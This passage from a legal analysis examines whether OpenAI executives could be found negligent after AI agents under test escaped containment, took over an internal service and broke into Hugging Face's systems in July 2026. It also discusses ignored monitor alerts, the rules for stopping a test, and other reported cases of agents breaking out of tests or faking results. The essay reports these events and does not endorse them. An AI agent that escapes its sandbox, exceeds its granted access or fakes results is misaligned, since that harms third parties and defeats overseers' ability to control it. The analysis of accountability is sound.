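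A fair judge would be cautious about treating this improvement as proof of earlier negligence. But the idea behind the rule is simple and old, since factories have long let workers stop a production line before looking for the fault.

A sound release gate for tests would also have required OpenAI to understand what the agents were doing together before switching them back on. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports the view of Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, that a long-running test can create new risks as it goes on. Each time the model gains a new ability, he says, staff should reassess whether to continue the test. The two days of repairs after 5 July were an obvious time to do this. OpenAI closed the security flaw that the agents had used, removed credentials they had shared and told the supplier of the affected software about the flaw,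 but it had not yet understood what the agents were doing together.

### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen it

The harm to be foreseen is that an agent being tested would escape and break into someone else's systems. The usual Japanese test for foreseeability doesn't require anyone to have foreseen which company it would enter or which flaws it would use.

By 7 July, OpenAI's staff collectively had good reason to expect an incident of this kind. They knew that, in less than seven weeks, agents within the company had reached the internet without permission, communicated when they should have been isolated and taken control of an internal service. OpenAI's later investigation also found that agents had used Hugging Face's website without permission on 26 May, in unrelated work. It is not clear whether anyone noticed at the time.

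A repair protects a defendant only if it was reasonable to believe that it had removed the danger. At the Akashi beach, the officials were liable even though the child fell through at a different spot from the earlier cave-ins. OpenAI's best defense is that it had repaired the known flaw, and the agents then exploited others that nobody had discovered. But OpenAI had closed one route while the models that had found it were still running, and whatever had led them to look for it had not changed.

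OpenAI may also have received more general warnings. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites an OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. IAPS mentions media reports that OpenAI had been warned that its training methods could lead to an incident like this one. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither identifies who received a warning. They could become very important if an investigator found the original messages.

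This evidence is much weaker against a particular executive. Negligence depends on what the defendant could have foreseen, and a court cannot combine what five employees knew and attribute it all to their boss. If Altman heard nothing before 19 July, the prosecution would have to argue that he should have created a system that told him, as Funayama argued about JR West's safety director. That argument is harder to make here than in the older cases because there was less time. The fire authority had pressed the Hotel New Japan for more than two years, whereas news of these events had 45 days to reach top executives.

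The evidence also grew stronger over that period. The signs in May would have justified an inquiry, which takes little effort. By 5 July, the evidence was strong enough to justify keeping the tests off until somebody could explain what had happened.

### Whether a better system would have prevented it

If OpenAI had left its tests off, these agents would almost certainly not have entered Hugging Face's systems that week. The intrusion came from tests that OpenAI launched after it resumed testing on 7 July. As with the untrained driver in the Karuizawa case, a court would not have to guess how a more careful version of the activity would have gone.

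OpenAI could answer that a delay would only have postponed the accident, since restarting the tests a week later with the same safeguards might have led to the same result in late July. To prove the accident was avoidable, an investigator would therefore have to show that a pause would have led to better safeguards. Some evidence suggests it would have, because once OpenAI understood the problem, it kept the tests switched off and extended its monitoring within weeks.

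OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitors after the incident, using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour, so its statement cannot show how well the monitors available in early July would have done. An independent tester could find out by running those monitors on the preserved records.

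A perfect alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI received a correct alert on 27 June, and the test continued. The monitor and the rule for stopping a test have to be judged together. The lack of a clear rule seems the more serious failure, because the existing security tool had already detected suspicious activity twice.

### What the executives could leave to their staff

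The chief executive of a large AI company can leave security alerts to trained responders, provided that the division of work is clear and he has seen no sign that it is failing.

The division of work at OpenAI may not have been clear, since the company now plans to specify which teams must join the response to misbehaving models and who makes the main decisions. An executive who never settled who could stop a dangerous test would face the same difficulty as the staff in the Yokohama hospital case. However, he could point out that OpenAI already had an incident response plan and on-call staff who investigated every alert.

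On the public record, a court could find serious failings in how OpenAI managed these tests, but it could not fairly convict Altman or any other named executive, even if the harm had been much worse. Nobody outside the company knows what these executives were told or what rules they had approved.

### Why the criminal law does not reach it

The agents entered computer systems and obtained limited internal data, so Japan's Article 211 could not apply however careless anyone had been. If they had entered a hospital's systems instead and a patient had died, the same decisions by executives could have led to a prosecution in Japan. That difference would have come from where the agents happened to look for help with their tests.

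American hacking law applies even if nobody is hurt, but it requires intent. According to the public record, OpenAI first linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, a week after it ended. The staff who saw agents reach the internet in May knew only that something had gone wrong inside OpenAI.

Changing the statute might not be simple either. Bailey, the former Justice Department official, told Johnson that such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology, so he was unsure that an amendment aimed at AI agents would help. The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would make such an amendment.

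### What changes after the first incident

OpenAI describes the July intrusion as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. An executive charged over it could say, with some justification, that nothing quite like it had happened before. Executives could not make that argument about a second incident, because OpenAI has called the first a "warning shot" and the head of any other leading lab could read its report.

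Johnson writes that such hacks went from unprecedented to seemingly routine within weeks, and links to a Reuters report of 29 September that OpenAI said its models had accessed Australian government systems. Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen more cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI, disclosed by outside researchers or the companies themselves. They also link to an NBC News report about a previously undisclosed case in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. An executive learns much less about the risk of a break-in from an agent faking a result than from one escaping a test.

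The date of disclosure can also mislead. A breach that OpenAI announced in September may have happened before July. If staff knew about it then, it was another warning they failed to heed. If nobody noticed it for months, it is evidence of poor detection. Only a breach that began after OpenAI learned of the July intrusion shows how well the company responded to that intrusion.

If a similar incident happened again, it would be hard to call unforeseeable, so a negligence case would mainly be about whether the executive could have prevented it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. An executive could cite this in their defence, arguing that nobody can be blamed for lacking a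 safeguard that does not exist.

But the argument could easily count against him. If he knew that no available safeguard would work, he would have to explain why he ran the test. Delaying an internal test burdens the public far less than closing TEPCO's nuclear plant would have, and after July 2026 the evidence of danger is much stronger. OpenAI has also shown that a lab can wait. It paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

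Holding executives responsible should not mean making labs give up tests of hacking ability, because those tests exist to protect the public. Without them, a lab would release its models without knowing what they could do. It is reasonable to demand that a lab delay the riskiest tests until it can show that its containment and monitoring work, and that it always have someone on duty with the power to stop a test.

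### The official investigations

On 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general made a similar demand in a joint letter led by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They asked OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could run them in a controlled and responsible way. They also asked it to preserve all relevant documents and not to punish staff for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activities. The letter gives OpenAI's leaders formal notice, much as the fire authority's lists of defects did for the hotel's president. If the tests cause another break-in, the leaders will not be able to say that the authorities never raised the matter.

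Alabama opened its own investigation on 24 August. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced it in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), which names the chief executive in its title and accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight". That accusation is overstated, since OpenAI had security alerts and people who investigated them. The subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) is addressed to an OpenAI company, not to Altman. It covers any unauthorised access by OpenAI's models during July 2026, not only the break-in at Hugging Face.

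The legal basis is Alabama's consumer protection law, including its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. This law is an awkward fit because the direct victim was another technology company. The state would have a stronger case if it found that OpenAI had told consumers its tests were safely contained when its managers knew they were not.

California followed with a subpoena in October as part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Delaware has also served one, the journalist Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Delaware's inquiry could be the most relevant to executives, because the state approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier and can ask whether the promised oversight of safety worked. Nguyen and colleagues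 also list inquiries by Montana, Florida, the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and a coalition of state attorneys general. None of these is a criminal prosecution of an executive over the incident.

To answer the five questions, an investigator would need:

- the messages that the internal team sent about what it saw on 26 May, and the names of everyone who received them;
- the record of the 27 June alert, including who gave the advice not to stop, who received it and who made the decision;
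- the incident file that OpenAI opened on 5 July, with any conditions it set for restarting the tests and the approval of 7 July;
- the written rules in force that summer on who could stop or restart a test;
- everything that Altman, Brockman, the internal safety group and the board's committee received about these events between 26 May and 20 July;
- any request to extend monitoring to the hacking tests, with the reply;
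- any earlier warning about the way OpenAI trained these models;
- the monitors as they existed in early July, and the records needed to test them;
- the private reports that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt gave OpenAI, with a list of what the company removed before publication;
- a list of every similar incident, showing when it happened and when staff first knew.

An investigator should also interview the people involved, including the two researchers who worked on OpenAI's internal investigation before the company dismissed them in October. Documents can show that a warning reached an executive's inbox, but the investigator may need witnesses to establish whether anyone explained what it meant.
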